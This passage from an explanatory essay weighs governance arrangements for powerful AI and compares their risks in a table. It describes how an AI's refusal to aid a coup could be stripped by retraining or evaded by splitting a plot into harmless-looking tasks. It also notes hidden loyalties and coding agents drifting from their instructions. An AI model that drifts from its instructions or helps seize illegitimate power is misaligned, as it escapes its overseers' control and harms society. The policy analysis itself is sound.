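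The two sides also need different amounts of evidence. One cheap, unstoppable weapon that could kill most people would be enough to show that unrestricted access is too dangerous. For cousin_it and Buterin to be right, defences must work against every cheap weapon that could kill most people, including those nobody has invented yet. But a single unstoppable weapon wouldn't be enough to establish Herd's conclusion. If it required a rare material or a particular machine, governments could restrict access to that and leave most uses of AI alone.

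### Arrangements between one and many

Several proposals are meant to avoid both a single ruler and unrestricted access for everyone. The table compares how each might address the two dangers and what outsiders would have to verify.

| Arrangement | Risk of conflict | Risk of permanent control | What others must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group shares one AI | Lower among members; outsiders may still attack | No one person rules, but the group might | The AI refuses any member's order to betray the rest |
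| A few states deter one another | Lower while threats are credible; false alarms could start a war | No state rules the world, but each could entrench itself at home | How far each rival's AI has advanced |
| States build AI in a joint project | Lower among members | Depends on the voting rules | No member has a secret project |
| Everyone can use a restricted AI | Fewer people can start a catastrophe | Still high, because the operator controls the AI | The operator has no unrestricted copy |
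| AI refuses to help seize power | Little direct effect | Lower, because plotters lose their workforce | Training worked and left no hidden loyalties |
| AI follows shared values | Lower if rivals accept the values | No ruler, but mistaken values could last | What the AI actually values |
| Everyone halts development | Lower, because there is less to win | Postponed | Nobody is training AI in secret |

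Herd prefers a small group to a single ruler, and would like a democratic process to direct the group. Without that process, nothing in the arrangement makes the members care about outsiders. The arrangement could also fail if the members disagreed about who should join or succeed them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage. Herd thinks rivals with nearly equal AI are unlikely to coexist for long, because the leaders would sabotage the rest. He finds only one exception fairly plausible, the United States and China, since nuclear weapons might discourage each from sabotaging the other. He expects this balance to weaken as AGI invents new weapons and people spread into space. Over a long enough period, an accident or a betrayal would become very likely.

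Kokotajlo would prefer an international body to govern AGI. Several governments would share its decisions, so it would have the final say only in the sense that the United Nations Security Council does. One reader replied that any of the Council's five permanent members can block a resolution. If each of five members had an independent 80% chance of approving a necessary action, all five would approve it only 33% of the time. But without a veto, a majority could turn the AGI against the minority. States that feared this would have a reason to stay out or to keep a secret programme.

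Under another proposal, a central operator would let ordinary people use a restricted version of very powerful AI. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* describes AI medical researchers that could invent new drugs for anyone but could not fulfill a request for a biological weapon. AI companies already provide access in roughly this way. This arrangement would spread many of the benefits of ASI and address Herd's fear of a vicious owner. But the operator would still decide what to forbid and could keep an unrestricted version, so users would have about as much power over the operator as customers have over a monopoly. If people could download an unrestricted model of similar ability, the restrictions would no longer protect anyone.

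Developers could also train AI to refuse to help anyone take over. Anthropic did this with its general-access Claude models. The constitution it published for them in January 2026 tells them not to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, even if Anthropic asks. Plotters' AI might then refuse to help them, as soldiers and officials might now. The study of coding agents gives some reason to think such refusals could last, because the agents drifted more from instructions that conflicted with their training.

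However, whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusal to help with a coup. The constitution also tells Claude to give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, so Claude should refuse to take part in a coup but not resist legitimate correction. A plotter inside the company could present retraining as legitimate. The constitution doesn't cover specialised models, and an army would probably want one. A plotter could also divide a coup into tasks that each looked harmless. Refusal would also do little to prevent war between states, because each government would describe its own military build-up as legitimate defence.

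Herd and cousin_it would both prefer an ASI that followed human morality, or no ASI at all, to either of the extremes they debated. An ASI with shared values could refuse both a tyrant and a terrorist, and rivals would have less to fear from one another if they trusted those values. One commenter argued that building such an ASI need not be much harder than building one that obeys a single person, since an AI that can weigh one person's conflicting wishes can weigh those of several people. But somebody has to choose whose wishes count and how much, and those who choose would hold enormous power until the AI was finished. If their choices or the training introduced a mistake, an AI that nobody could overrule might preserve it. Rivals would also have to take the AI's values on trust until researchers could read them reliably.

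A halt would avoid that problem while it lasted. Buterin thinks the least intrusive way to slow dangerous AI is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware, since inspectors can find chips more easily than ideas. Blockmedia's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Suggests Temporary Global Computing Resource Restriction* reports his proposal for a "soft pause", which would restrict the world's computing power for one to two years if ASI posed a serious risk. Buterin expects armed forces to demand an exemption and thinks governments must refuse, because AI progress confined to the military might be more dangerous than open progress. Better algorithms could let a secret project succeed with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites as the treaty went on. A two-year pause would give people time to install some of Buterin's defences, but when it ended the rivals would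 still have the same reasons to race unless they had reached another agreement by then.
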